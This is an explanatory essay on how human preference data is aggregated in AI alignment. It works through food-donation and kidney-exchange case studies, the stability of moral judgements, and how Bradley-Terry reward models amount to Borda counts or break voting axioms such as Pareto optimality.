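The models spread donations more evenly and sent more of them to poor neighbourhoods, without longer drives. Choosing recipients at random also spread donations evenly, with a Gini index of 32, so the even spread alone is not much of an achievement. But random choice would not favour poorer neighbourhoods, so the shift towards them does reflect what participants asked for. The simulation left out recipients that were closed or could not handle the food, but the staff may have had other reasons for their choices that the records did not show, so some of the improvement might disappear in daily use.

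### Public judgements in a kidney exchange

In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) gave public judgements a smaller role. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants. Several sets often tie, and the usual algorithm picks one arbitrarily. Freedman and colleagues used the public's answers only to break these ties, because they had not asked anyone to compare different numbers of patients.

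The researchers first asked 100 people online which facts about a patient should and should not count. The most popular answers were age, health-related behaviour and general health. Another 289 people then compared all 28 pairs of eight invented patients. The patients were 30 or 70 years old, had consumed one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission.

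Freedman and colleagues pooled all the answers in one Bradley-Terry model, as developers do when they train a reward model, instead of modelling each person separately. Their model gives patient i a score pᵢ and predicts that a random respondent will choose i over j with probability pᵢ/(pᵢ + pⱼ). The young light drinker without cancer scored 1, the same patient with cancer 0.236, and the old heavy drinker with cancer 0.003. From the first two scores, the model predicts that 81% of people would choose the patient without cancer. Freedman and colleagues point out that the scores do not imply that saving this patient is four times as important. Noothigattu and colleagues say that using such scores as measures of social benefit is arguably the main limitation of the method.

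The size of the scores made almost no difference. When Freedman and colleagues replaced them with evenly spaced numbers in the same order, their simulated exchange matched nearly the same kinds of patients. The exchange matched about 62% of patients with or without tie-breaking, but with tie-breaking it matched patients with the top profile nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one. Tie-breaking mostly affected pairs with a type O patient or a type AB donor, which are the hardest to match.

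If only the order of the patients matters, errors in people's answers do harm only where they could reverse that order, which is most likely for patients with similar scores. The young heavy drinker without cancer scored 0.103 and the old light drinker without cancer 0.070, so the predicted split in people's choices between them is only 60 to 40.

### The same questions for two weeks

People's answers also change most on close calls of this kind. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people recruited online which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney. Participants answered 60 such questions per session in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared in every session, with the patients and their features reordered to make the repeats harder to recognise.

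In the larger of two studies, participants saw each of the six pairs of patients twice per session, or up to 20 times in all. The patients differed in the years of life they would gain, their elderly dependents, their time on the waiting list, the hours they could work afterwards and their weight. Boerstler and colleagues analysed the 52 participants who answered at least half of the questions. They defined a person's stability on a pair as the share of answers that matched their more frequent choice, so someone who chose the same patient 16 times out of 20 was 80% stable.

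| Pair | Answers for the more popular patient | Average stability | Mean time for usual choice | Mean time for the other choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three easy pairs | over 99% | 99.0–99.6% | – | – |
| Controversial pair 1 | 63.2% | 85.8% | 10.0 s | 11.4 s |
| Controversial pair 2 | 52.9% | 86.4% | 9.1 s | 13.7 s |
| Controversial pair 3 | 71.9% | 87.9% | 9.1 s | 12.4 s |

On the controversial pairs, between 12% and 14% of answers went against the person's usual choice. In the smaller study, with 19 participants and simpler patient profiles, the figure was between 5% and 10%. The stability measure makes people look steadier than they are, because the share of answers matching a person's usual choice cannot fall below 50%. Someone who answered 20 times by tossing a coin would on average count as 59% stable. Judging by the spread of individual results on the first controversial pair, two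 of a person's answers picked at random would differ about a fifth of the time. That rate is more relevant to a survey that asks each question once.

Five of the 52 people never changed an answer on any of the six pairs, while others split their answers to a controversial pair almost evenly. Haste does not seem to explain the changes, since people took longer over their unusual answers than over their usual ones. The number of features to compare does not seem to explain them either, since people were 99% stable on an easy pair that differed in all five.

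The best predictor of stable answers was the gap between the two patients' total scores, which Boerstler and colleagues calculated by estimating how much weight each participant gave to each feature. On the controversial pairs, participants with a larger gap were more stable, with a rank correlation of 0.54. Part of this correlation is built in because the weights were estimated from the same answers, so repeatedly switching between two patients brings their estimated scores closer together. The longer response times are independent evidence that people found these choices hard.

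Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Predictions from two sessions of the same person matched on 79.6% of pairs on average, compared with 73.4% for different people. To see how much disagreement came from the fitting itself, they simulated participants who applied a fixed rule without error. Predictions from these participants' sessions matched on only 88.6% of pairs, so fitting a model to about 60 answers could account for more than half of the disagreement between a real person's sessions.

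Boerstler and colleagues take the remaining difference as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next. But a real person who follows a fixed rule and sometimes makes mistakes would also agree with themselves less than an invented participant who never makes any. A better comparison would have the invented participants make mistakes as often as the real ones.

### Which changes average out

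Random slips are the easiest kind of change to deal with. If someone prefers patient A but independently slips on 14% of answers, the majority of five answers is wrong only 2.2% of the time. Slips can also cancel out across people. If 60 people prefer A, 40 prefer B and everyone slips 14% of the time, A can still expect a majority, with about 57 votes.

The second calculation relies on both sides choosing against their own preference equally often. In the driverless-car example, the 60 chose their preferred option only 70% of the time and the 40 almost always did, so B won once the answers were pooled. The kidney studies suggest that this could easily happen, because people answer less consistently when they find a choice close. Modelling each person first and then giving each model one vote avoids the problem, provided everyone has answered enough questions to show their usual choice.

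Averaging over sessions does not correct for drift in a person's judgements. Suppose a woman chooses A in seven sessions and then B in the last three. A model fitted to all ten sessions predicts A with 70% probability, so its vote always goes to A. If she has changed her mind for good, the model will be wrong about every such case from now on, and more answers from the early sessions would only raise its predicted probability of A. If she was in an unusual mood during the last three sessions, the model is right, but the ten sessions alone cannot show which explanation is true.

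Indifference causes a different error. Someone who considers A and B equally deserving may answer at random, but 20 random answers split evenly only 18% of the time. After a split of 12 to 8, the model scores A slightly higher, and a system that follows the higher score gives the kidney to patients like A every time. More answers narrow the gap between the scores, but the system still doesn't treat the two patients equally. Boerstler and colleagues note that the choice matters to the patients even when the person deciding is indifferent. A lottery between patients with nearly equal scores would represent an indifferent person better.

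A model with the wrong form can predict a person's answers badly even if those answers are perfectly stable. Some staff at 412 Food Rescue favoured mid-sized recipients. Suppose one of them always prefers an organisation with 500 clients both to one with 100 and to one with 900. A linear model needs a positive weight on size to explain the first preference and a negative weight to explain the second. If both questions come up equally often, the best-fitting weight is zero, and the model gives each option a 50% chance on questions that this person answers the same way every time. To fit these answers, a model's score must be able to rise and then fall with size. Lee and colleagues tried more flexible models, including neural networks and decision trees, but the linear one predicted participants' answers best, perhaps because there were so few answers per person.

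For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), researchers interviewed 20 members of the public about how hospitals should allocate kidneys. They treat noise in people's answers as a separate issue from whether a model can represent how people weigh the relevant facts and combine them into a judgement. They warn that the wrong kind of model can be inaccurate and lead people to distrust its decisions.

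### Slips or preferences still forming

Treating changed answers as noise assumes that people already have a preference and sometimes fail to report it. The easy pairs support this view, since people with no settled views would be unlikely to give the same answer 99% of the time. But on the hard pairs, changed answers were rarely misclicks. In the larger kidney study, participants had to confirm each choice and could go back, but did so in fewer than 2% of cases.

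The interviews in *WeBuildAI* suggest that some participants worked out their preferences while answering. Several felt that they had applied their rules inconsistently in the first few comparisons. One volunteer had sometimes favoured larger organisations and sometimes smaller ones. While writing a scoring rule, the volunteer decided that size should not matter, then used the next round of comparisons to test that rule.

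The way Lee and colleagues asked also influenced the answers. The comparisons reminded one staff member of her daily work and led her to emphasise travel time, whereas her written rule emphasised income and poverty. Neither was a mistake, because each followed from a different way of thinking about the same task. She chose the model fitted to her comparisons, since she considered travel time and the date of the last donation most important in practice. The director of a shelter and food pantry chose his written rule, although it predicted only 76% of his answers and the fitted model predicted 90%, because he thought that policy should come from principles and not from case-by-case decisions. He chose the worse model if the aim is to predict what people will say, but if the aim is to represent what they endorse on reflection, the rule's lower score shows only that his answers did not always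 follow his principles.

These two views call for different surveys. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) proposes asking people about kidney allocation repeatedly over time, so that the results are more likely to reflect deeply held views than fleeting ones. This works well when answers vary with passing moods. But if people are still forming their views in the early sessions, averaging all the sessions mixes unfinished judgements with finished ones. It would then be better to give later answers more weight, or to show people where their answers conflict and let them decide.

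*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) takes up the same distinction for AI systems trained on feedback that changes over time. Comparing sessions by date would help to make this distinction. If changes are random slips, a person's first session should agree with the tenth as much as with the second. If views drift, agreement should fall as the sessions get further apart. If people form their views while answering, late sessions should agree with each other more than early ones. Boerstler and colleagues average over all pairs of sessions, so their figures cannot show which of these patterns occurred.

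## Standard reward modelling as a Borda count

Developers of language models usually fit one set of scores to all their annotators' pooled comparisons, as Freedman and colleagues did with their eight kidney patients. This has the same effect as choosing a voting rule, though developers may not think of it that way. If annotators have compared every pair of responses, and the reward model can give each response any score, the fitted scores rank the responses by Borda count.

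### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

The Bradley-Terry model gives each response y a reward r(y). It predicts that an annotator will prefer y to another response z with probability

σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The chance depends only on the gap, so adding the same number to every reward does not change it.

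Training adjusts the rewards to minimise a loss, to which each recorded comparison adds −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)). This term is close to zero if the winner's reward is much higher than the loser's and large if it is much lower. The rewards with the smallest total loss are those that make the annotators' answers most probable.

Suppose there are only two responses, A and B, and 55% of annotators prefer A. If A's reward exceeds B's by d, the average loss is −0.55 log σ(d) − 0.45 log σ(−d). Its slope is σ(d) − 0.55, so the loss is smallest when σ(d) = 0.55, or d ≈ 0.20. With two responses, the model can match the annotators' split exactly.

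### Why the best fit follows the Borda count

With three or more responses, each reward affects several comparisons at once. Write P(y, z) for the share of annotators who prefer y to z, and suppose they compare every pair equally often. When r(y) changes, each rival z contributes σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y, z) to the slope of the loss. These contributions must cancel out at the minimum, so

sum of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over all rivals z = sum of P(y, z) over all rivals z.

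The right-hand side is y's Borda count, the average number of rivals that annotators rank below it, and the left-hand side is the model's prediction of that number. The best fit therefore matches each response's total, even if it predicts every pair incorrectly.

It remains to show that a higher total means a higher reward. Adding ½ to both sides counts y as tied with itself, so the sum on the left now covers all responses. The left-hand side is then f(r(y)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(z)) over all responses z. The function f is the same for every y, and it increases with t because every term does, so the response with the higher Borda count must have the higher reward.

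Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on calculating tournament results. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and Lester Ford in 1957. They all assumed the model correctly described how the probabilities arose. The ranking result does not need that assumption, and Lowell Anderson and colleagues published it in 2009 in nearly the form above.

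Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) applied the result to RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning*. The loss may have no minimum, because if everyone prefers one response to all others, raising its reward always reduces the loss further. They therefore added a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared rewards. This adds a multiple of r(y) to the left-hand side of the equation, which still increases with r(y), so the ranking remains the same.

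Their theorem covers hidden context, their term for any cause of disagreement that the reward model does not receive as an input. The most obvious kind is the annotator's identity. In their example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, who are mostly well off. Most of these customers prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college, so the chatbot learns to offer less of that information. This benefits the majority slightly but deprives poorer students of advice they depend on.

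### How the majority's favourite can lose

Suppose 55% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to both B and C, so A is the Condorcet winner. But the Borda totals are 1.45 for B, 1.10 for A and 0.45 for C. The fitted rewards follow the same order, at about 0.53 for B, 0 for A and −0.99 for C.

| Comparison | Annotators who prefer the first | Reward model's prediction |
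|---|---|---|
| A to B | 55% | 37% |
| A to C | 55% | 73% |
| B to C | 100% | 82% |

The predictions are wrong for every pair, but they give A the right total, since 0.37 + 0.73 = 0.55 + 0.55. No set of rewards could match all three splits. A does equally well against B and C, which would require B and C to have the same reward, but annotators unanimously prefer B to C. This example has no Condorcet cycle, so the Bradley-Terry model can fail to fit even without one.

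If the developers remove C, A's reward exceeds B's by 0.20 and A wins. Including C therefore reverses the result, even though nobody ranks C first. A near-copy had the same effect in the earlier Borda example with five voters.

Reinforcement learning can then magnify the reversal. In the idealised case Halpern and colleagues describe, training multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(βr), where r is the response's reward and β is larger when the penalty for drifting from the starting model is weaker, then rescales the results to add up to one. If all three responses start out equally likely and β is 5, the trained model gives B 93% of the time and A 7%. With only A and B, it would give A 73% of the time. According to *Regularization in the Axiomatic Approach to Learning from Human Preferences*, the Borda count still fails key axioms of social choice theory even with this penalty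 included.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators may have an incentive to misreport their preferences. In the example, the 55% could say they prefer C to B. If they all did so, B's total would fall to 0.90 and C's would rise to 1.00, so A would win with 1.10. This works as long as more than 35 of every 100 annotators misreport in this way. Paid annotators who cannot see each other's answers would struggle to coordinate this, but an organised group of users giving feedback on a public chatbot might manage it.

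Which response wins can also depend on which pairs annotators compare. If they never compare A with C, the best fit puts A about 0.20 above B, and B far above C, so A wins. If they never compare A with B, the best fit puts A about 0.20 above C, and B far above C, so B wins. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) show in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that fitted rewards can contradict majority preferences even when annotators compare all pairs equally often. They study rewards that depend linearly on a response's features, for which the Borda result no longer holds. Under such restrictions, a reward model can even rank two responses against the annotators' unanimous preference.

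### Near-duplicate responses

C comes directly after B in both groups' rankings, so it could be a clumsier wording of the same answer. Adding C reverses the result only if more than 65% of annotators prefer B to C, so C has to be noticeably worse than B. If C were an exact copy and annotators split evenly between the two, B's total would be only 0.95 and A would still win.

Even if C is a different answer altogether, the result still depends on how many wordings of each answer are in the sample. Suppose the developers sample five wordings of A, five of B and one of C, and annotators don't care about wording. Each version of A then beats 5.30 of the ten other responses on average, and each version of B beats 5.25, so A wins, whereas B won with one wording of each. In general, B comes first only if C makes up more than a tenth of the responses.

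Halpern and colleagues set out two conditions for a method to be robust to near-duplicates. When developers add a response almost identical to an existing one, the two should receive almost the same reward, and the rewards of existing responses should hardly change. Ariel Procaccia, Benjamin Schiffer and Shirley Zhang proved in 2025 that standard Bradley-Terry fitting is not robust in this sense. They proposed giving each response a weight and multiplying each comparison's contribution to the loss by the weights of the two responses compared.

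The weights are calculated from a space in which each response is a point and similar responses lie close together. A response's weight is the share of the space that lies nearer to it than to any other response in the sample. Five wordings of A therefore share roughly the weight that one wording would have had. If A, B and C each occupy a third of the space, B wins both with one wording of each and with the sample of eleven.

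The result no longer depends on how many paraphrases the sample contains, but it depends on how the developers measure similarity. If their measure places C so close to B that C's share of the space is less than a tenth, A wins again. The proof also assumes that preferences change gradually with distance, so that two nearly identical responses split annotators almost evenly. This assumption can fail when a response has a wrong digit in a drug dose, since the error may barely change the response's position, yet every annotator who notices it will prefer the correct version.

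Reward models have their own measure of similarity. They usually convert a response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and calculate the reward from it, so responses with the same embedding get the same reward. In the example, if B and C share an embedding, the comparisons between them have no effect and A wins by 0.20, but if A and C share one, B wins by 0.97.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, analyse how an embedding's level of detail affects reward learning. A coarse embedding discards real differences between responses, while a detailed one exposes more comparisons that no single set of rewards can fit. On three preference datasets, the total error was often lowest for embeddings of intermediate size. However, fitting the pooled answers better does not necessarily treat the people who gave them more fairly. In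 the example, merging B and C helps the 55%, and merging A and C helps the 45%.

### Taking a majority vote first

Developers can also settle each pair by majority vote before they fit the rewards. The 55% preference for A over B then becomes a single label, "A beats B". Every P(y, z) in the derivation above becomes 1 or 0, so a response's total is the number of rivals it beats by majority. Ranking options by this number is the Copeland rule, which Arthur Copeland proposed in 1951. In the example, A has two wins, B one and C none, so A comes first.

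Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) call this method Copeland RLHF in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*. They prove that when every annotator gives a complete ranking, the method always puts a Condorcet winner first and respects unanimous preferences. It also returns the ranking formed by pairwise majority preferences whenever one exists. Halpern and colleagues write that many prominent developers already reduce annotators' answers to majority labels because they regard the minority's answers as noise.

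A Condorcet winner wins every comparison after this step, so the loss has no minimum and the rewards depend on the penalty that keeps them finite. If the penalty is 0.05 times the sum of the squared rewards, the rewards in the example are 1.76 for A, 0 for B and −1.76 for C. With a tenth of that penalty, they are about 3.4, 0 and −3.4. The order stays the same, but reinforcement learning also responds to the size of the gaps, which now carries little information about annotators. The gap between A and B equals the gap between B and C, although only 55% of annotators prefer A to B and all of them prefer B to C.

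The Copeland rule does not solve the problem of near-duplicates either. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each response has one win and all three tie. Adding a slightly worse copy of C, which loses to both B and C but beats A, gives B and C two wins each. A still has only one, so it drops out of the tie.

### Loss functions for other voting rules

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes loss functions as implicit rules for combining preferences, which developers often adopt without examining them as such. Developers could instead start from a voting rule and look for a loss that produces it. This is difficult for rules such as Copeland's, which count wins, because a count changes in jumps. Training needs a loss that changes smoothly, so that even a small adjustment to the rewards raises or lowers it.

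An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, replace the jumps with steep curves. For a comparison in which one response's reward exceeds the other's by Δ, their soft Copeland loss is

−y · tanh[β(σ(Δ/τ) − ½)] + (λ/2)Δ²,

where y is 1 if the annotator preferred the first response and −1 otherwise. The tanh term levels off at both ends, so once a response is clearly ahead, a larger lead earns almost nothing more. The numbers β and τ control how sharp the curve is, and λ keeps the rewards finite. For two responses on their own, An and colleagues prove that the best fit always favours the one the majority prefers.

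Even so, the loss need not rank three or more responses by the Copeland rule. Their further theorem shows that a sharp enough curve counts how many rivals a response beats according to the fitted rewards, not according to annotators. Because each annotator's answer enters the loss separately, a majority of 99% also still has more influence than one of 55%.

In the worked example, let β be 4, τ be 1 and the three pairs have equal weight. A's reward then exceeds B's by about 2 when λ is 0.001, but B's exceeds A's by about 0.15 when λ is 1. This happens because the stronger penalty keeps the gaps in the middle of the curve, where it is nearly straight and the loss behaves much like a Borda count. A developer who wants the Copeland rule gets it more reliably by first taking the majority vote on each pair, provided several annotators have labelled each one.

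An and colleagues also give a loss for the Kemeny rule, which chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest of the annotators' pairwise preferences. The loss, σ(−yΔ/τ), is close to 0 when the rewards agree with an annotator's answer and close to 1 when they disagree, so its sum over all answers approximates the number of contradictions. In the example, the ranking A, B, C contradicts an average of 0.90 preferences per annotator and B, A, C contradicts 1.00, so the Kemeny rule puts A first.

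The table of properties in An and colleagues' paper contradicts itself on soft Kemeny. It lists the rule as always selecting a Condorcet winner but as sometimes rejecting a response that more than half of annotators rank first. Such a response beats every rival by majority, so it is a Condorcet winner. An and colleagues tested their losses only in synthetic experiments, so how well these losses work for training language models remains an open question.

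### One annotator per comparison

Xiao and colleagues ask why RLHF works well in practice if the Borda count violates so many requirements. They answer that developers usually pay only one annotator to label each comparison. They assume that exactly one person compares each pair of responses to a prompt, but allow different people to label different pairs and the labels to form cycles. Every P(y, z) is then 1 or 0 without any vote, so standard RLHF coincides with Copeland RLHF. The reward model puts first any response that beats all others in the recorded labels, and if the labels form a ranking, it reproduces that ranking.

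The theorem does not cover what Xiao and colleagues call majority consistency, the condition that if more than half of annotators rank a response first, the aggregate ranking must also put it first. They note that this condition has no clear meaning if annotators' preferences can be cyclic.

A "majority" in the theorem is one person's answer. Suppose a different, randomly chosen annotator labels each pair in the example. Everyone prefers B to C, so only the other two labels vary.

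| A or B? | A or C? | Probability | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 30% | A |
| A | C | 25% | Three-way tie |
| B | Either | 45% | B |

The reward model always follows the recorded labels, as the theorem implies, but it ranks the annotators' Condorcet winner first only 30% of the time and ranks B first more often. If one person labels all three pairs, A wins 55% of the time and B wins 45%, the same as letting a randomly chosen annotator decide. This second case is closer to OpenAI's practice, quoted by Xiao and colleagues, of having a labeller rank four to nine responses to a prompt.

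The theorem also treats every prompt in isolation, whereas a reward model has to generalise. If a thousand similar prompts offer the same choice between A, B and C, the labels will favour A over B in about 550 cases and B over A in about 450. A model that gives the same three rewards each time is fitting the original percentages again, and it ranks B first. Using one label per pair therefore ranks the majority's favourite first only to the extent that the reward model fails to generalise, which makes it a poor explanation of RLHF's success. Xiao and colleagues call the agreement with majorities in practice largely incidental, a result of limited budgets.

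### Is the broadly acceptable answer the wrong one?

A better defence of the Borda count is that B may be the right winner. Nobody ranks B last, while 45% of annotators rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring responses that many people find acceptable over those that a narrow majority loves and others strongly dislike. Developers have some reason to avoid polarising responses in a chatbot that gives the same kind of answer to millions of people.

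The same defence applies to an example that *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) presents as a point against the Borda count. Two people rank three colours red, green, blue, and three people rank them blue, red, green. Red wins with 7 points to blue's 6 and green's 2, although three of the five people like blue best. Maura-Rivero and colleagues find this counterintuitive, but all five people rank red first or second, while two rank blue last.

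Critics reply that the Borda count can favour bland responses over distinctive ones. It also treats each step in a ranking as equally important, and comparisons do not show whether that is true. Suppose the 55% value A at 10, B at 9 and C at 0, and the 45% value B at 10, C at 9 and A at 0. B's average value is 9.45 and A's is 5.5, so a utilitarian would choose B. But if the 55% value B at 1 and the 45% value A at 8, A's average is 9.1 and B's is 5.05, so a utilitarian would choose A. The rankings, and therefore the Borda totals, are the same in both cases.

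C's position gives some evidence of how strongly people feel, since those who rank A below a poor response probably dislike A more than those who rank it just below B. Critics of Arrow's independence condition make the same argument about third candidates in elections. The argument is weaker for language models because nobody nominated C. A model happened to generate it, and a different sample might have contained an even worse response that everybody ranked below A.

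### How often annotators disagree

All these rules give the same ranking if annotators are unanimous, or if the Bradley-Terry model describes their preferences exactly. In the second case, the majority always prefers the response with the higher reward. Halpern and colleagues say that standard methods have worked well on tasks where evaluators largely agree, but that ideas of correct behaviour differ across backgrounds and cultures. Siththaranjan and colleagues cite a high level of disagreement in the work behind a 2022 dataset from the AI company Anthropic.

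The usual measure of disagreement is the agreement rate, the chance that two annotators choose the same response. Annotators with the same values would still disagree sometimes, since two answers from the same person differed about a fifth of the time on the hardest kidney questions. An agreement rate can't be calculated from a dataset with one label per comparison, so collecting only one label, as Xiao and colleagues recommend, also hides the disagreement that would make the choice of aggregation rule important.

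Even an accurate average agreement rate does not show whether the rules would conflict. In the worked example, two random annotators agree 50.5% of the time about A and B, 50.5% about A and C, and always about B and C, which averages 67%. The average is also 67% if 79% of annotators prefer A to B, 79% prefer A to C and 79% prefer B to C, but then the Borda count, the Copeland rule and the Kemeny rule all put A first. To tell these situations apart, developers need several annotators for each comparison, and comparisons among more than two responses to the same prompt.

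Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, a way to find disagreement without knowing who gave which answer. It predicts a range of possible scores for each response instead of one number, and a wide range indicates that something unrecorded affects people's answers. They tried it on Anthropic's dataset, in which some raters had to prefer helpful and honest responses and others had to prefer responses that did not comply with harmful requests. The method detected the conflict without data on which instructions applied. When the researchers marked down responses with a wide range of scores, the reward model much less often preferred responses that complied with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safety training.

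In that test, the disagreement came from two instructions the researchers already knew about. Differences in people's values may leave a less distinct pattern. A wide range shows only that people disagree about a response. Developers still have to decide whether to follow the majority, the Borda count or some other rule.

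## When a reward model overrules a unanimous preference

The Borda count never reverses a unanimous preference. If every annotator prefers A to B, anyone who ranks B above some third response also ranks A above it, so A's total is higher. The same is true of a Bradley-Terry reward model that can give each response any score. But a reward model also has to score responses that nobody has compared, so it calculates the reward from a response's features. This restricts the scores it can give, and it can then score B above A even though every annotator prefers A.

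### Responses as points, voters as directions

In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge and colleagues study this restriction in a setting they call linear social choice. Each response is a point whose coordinates are its features. Each voter has a direction, which is a list of weights, one for each feature. A response's value to a voter is the sum of its features, each multiplied by the voter's weight for it. For a voter with direction (1, 1), a response at (2, 1) has value 1 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 3. The reward model is also a single direction, θ, which is trained to minimize the loss on all the voters' comparisons.

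In a language model, the features would be the embedding, and θ would be the final step that turns the embedding into a score. The setting fits a reward model whose embedding stays fixed while developers train that final step.

A linear reward can produce only some rankings. In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) give the example of three responses with a single feature, whose values are 0, 1 and 2. A positive weight ranks them 2, 1, 0 and a negative weight ranks them 0, 1, 2. No weight produces the other four rankings, including the two that put the middle response first.

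Ge and colleagues test reward models against two requirements, Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency. The second requires a reward model to return the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if such a ranking exists and a linear reward can produce it. Ge and colleagues prove that fitting a linear reward with any of a wide class of convex losses, including the Bradley-Terry loss, can violate both requirements.

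### A worked reversal

Suppose 60% of voters have direction (1, 1) and 40% have direction (−1, 0). They compare three responses, A, B and C, and a near-copy of each. The copies of A and B lie 0.01 to the left of the originals. The copy of C, C′, lies 0.01 to the left of C and 0.02 above it.

| Response | Position | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 3 | −2 | 0.54 |
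| B | (1, 1) | 2 | −1 | 0.28 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C′ | (−0.01, 0.02) | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.002 |

The two groups rank A, B and C in opposite orders, but both prefer C′ to C. The Bradley-Terry loss over all fifteen pairs is smallest when θ is about (0.26, 0.02). Compared with C, C′ then loses 0.0026 in reward for lying further left and gains only 0.0005 for lying higher, so the reward model ranks it below C although every voter prefers it. This ranking also violates pairwise majority consistency, because the 60% outvote the others on every disputed pair and a reward with direction (1, 1) would reproduce their ranking.

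θ can be derived approximately without the copies. Voters split 60 to 40 on each of the three remaining pairs, so the best fit gives A, B and C evenly spaced scores. Their horizontal coordinates are 2, 1 and 0, which are also evenly spaced, so the best fit is (0.27, 0), which gives the vertical coordinate no weight. Adding the copies changes this only slightly.

The printed proof puts C′ where the 60% would not prefer it to C. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) uses the position given here, which fixes the example.

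The reversal in the training data depends on C′ lying close to C. If all three copies were five times as far from their originals, the comparison between C′ and C would change θ enough for the model to rank the two correctly. But the fitted reward also applies to responses that were not in the training data. A response at (−10, 20) is worth 10 to both groups, more than A is worth to either, yet its reward is about −2.1, so reinforcement learning would steer the language model away from it.

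### Why the unanimous comparison loses

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, attribute the reversal to the length of θ. Doubling θ doubles the gap between any two rewards. If voters agree about a pair and the model ranks it correctly, a larger gap always reduces the loss. If voters disagree, a larger gap makes the model more confident, and beyond some point the minority's answers add more to the loss than the majority's answers remove. The disputes about A, B and C therefore keep θ short. Hollender and Kraiczy compare this limit to a budget that is influenced most by frequent comparisons and by comparisons between distant responses.

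They show the effect of a limit by itself by using a single voter and fixing the length of θ at 1. The voter's direction is (0.5, 1), and the responses are D at (1, 0), E at (0, 0) and F at (−0.01, 0.01). The voter values these at 0.5, 0 and 0.005, and so ranks them D, F, E.

| Direction of the reward | Loss on D against E and F | Loss on F against E | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The voter's own, (0.45, 0.89) | 0.990 | 0.691 | 1.681 |
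| (1, 0) | 0.624 | 0.698 | 1.322 |

The direction (1, 0) ranks E above F, although the only voter prefers F. It still has the smaller loss, because its loss is 0.37 lower on the two comparisons with D and only 0.007 higher on the third. Without the limit on length, θ could point in the voter's own direction and lengthen until the loss on all three comparisons was close to zero.

### More flexible reward functions

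Hollender and Kraiczy prove that replacing a linear reward with a polynomial of any fixed degree does not restore either requirement. Their counterexample for degree d uses d(d + 1) + 2 responses, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10.

Hollender and Kraiczy construct an example in which two-thirds of voters care only about a feature x and one-third only about a feature y. In every pair of responses but one, the response that is better on x is worse on y. In the remaining pair, one response is slightly better on both features, so all voters prefer it. The responses lie on parallel lines along which y falls by 2 whenever x rises by 1, so the function −x − y rises by 1. They position the responses so that −x − y gives the rewards that an unrestricted model would choose if the two responses in the remaining pair were identical. No other polynomial of the permitted degree gives those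 rewards. When the two responses differ very slightly, the best-fitting polynomial therefore stays close to −x − y, despite the extra flexibility, and gives the unanimously preferred response the lower reward.

A similar construction works for neural networks with one hidden layer. For every fixed width of at least two, Pareto optimality can fail under some limit on the size of the network's parameters. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the same is true of deeper networks and transformers. For any finite set of responses, a polynomial of high enough degree can produce whatever scores the Borda count requires, but a polynomial of that degree can fail on a larger set.

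### Spreading the comparisons evenly

Developers can also change the data. In linear social choice, a voter's answer to a comparison depends only on the direction from one response to the other. Hollender and Kraiczy consider an ideal dataset in which these directions cover the space evenly and the two responses in each comparison are always the same distance apart. If at least two voters' preferences point in different directions, the best linear reward satisfies Pareto optimality, even for pairs that nobody compared.

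The proof relies on symmetry. With such data, the loss on a voter's comparisons depends only on the length of θ and its angle to that voter's direction. If θ ranks two responses against a unanimous preference, rotating it towards the direction that all voters prefer can bring it closer to every voter's direction, which reduces the loss. The original θ therefore wasn't the best fit.

For the Bradley-Terry loss, the symmetry also implies that θ points along the weighted average of the voters' directions, each scaled to length one. In the example with the 60% and the 40%, this direction is about (0.06, 1.00). It ranks C′ above C, as every voter does. But the 60% value a response at (1, −0.5) at 0.5 and prefer it to C, while this reward ranks it below C, so pairwise majority consistency over the whole space still fails.

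Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this second failure matters. With two groups of voters, the requirement forces the reward to follow the larger group completely. The reward would therefore switch direction when a group grew from 49% to 51%, whereas many developers would prefer a compromise.

Developers can easily make the lengths equal by dividing the difference between two responses' features by its length before calculating the loss. If lengths depend on direction, Pareto optimality can fail even when the directions are evenly spread. Covering all directions is harder, because developers would have to reweight comparisons or collect new ones, and an embedding may have hundreds of dimensions. The meaning of even coverage is also unclear, since doubling the scale of one feature changes which directions look common. Hollender and Kraiczy leave open whether an embedding space has a natural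 standard for this.

### A rule that protects unanimity directly

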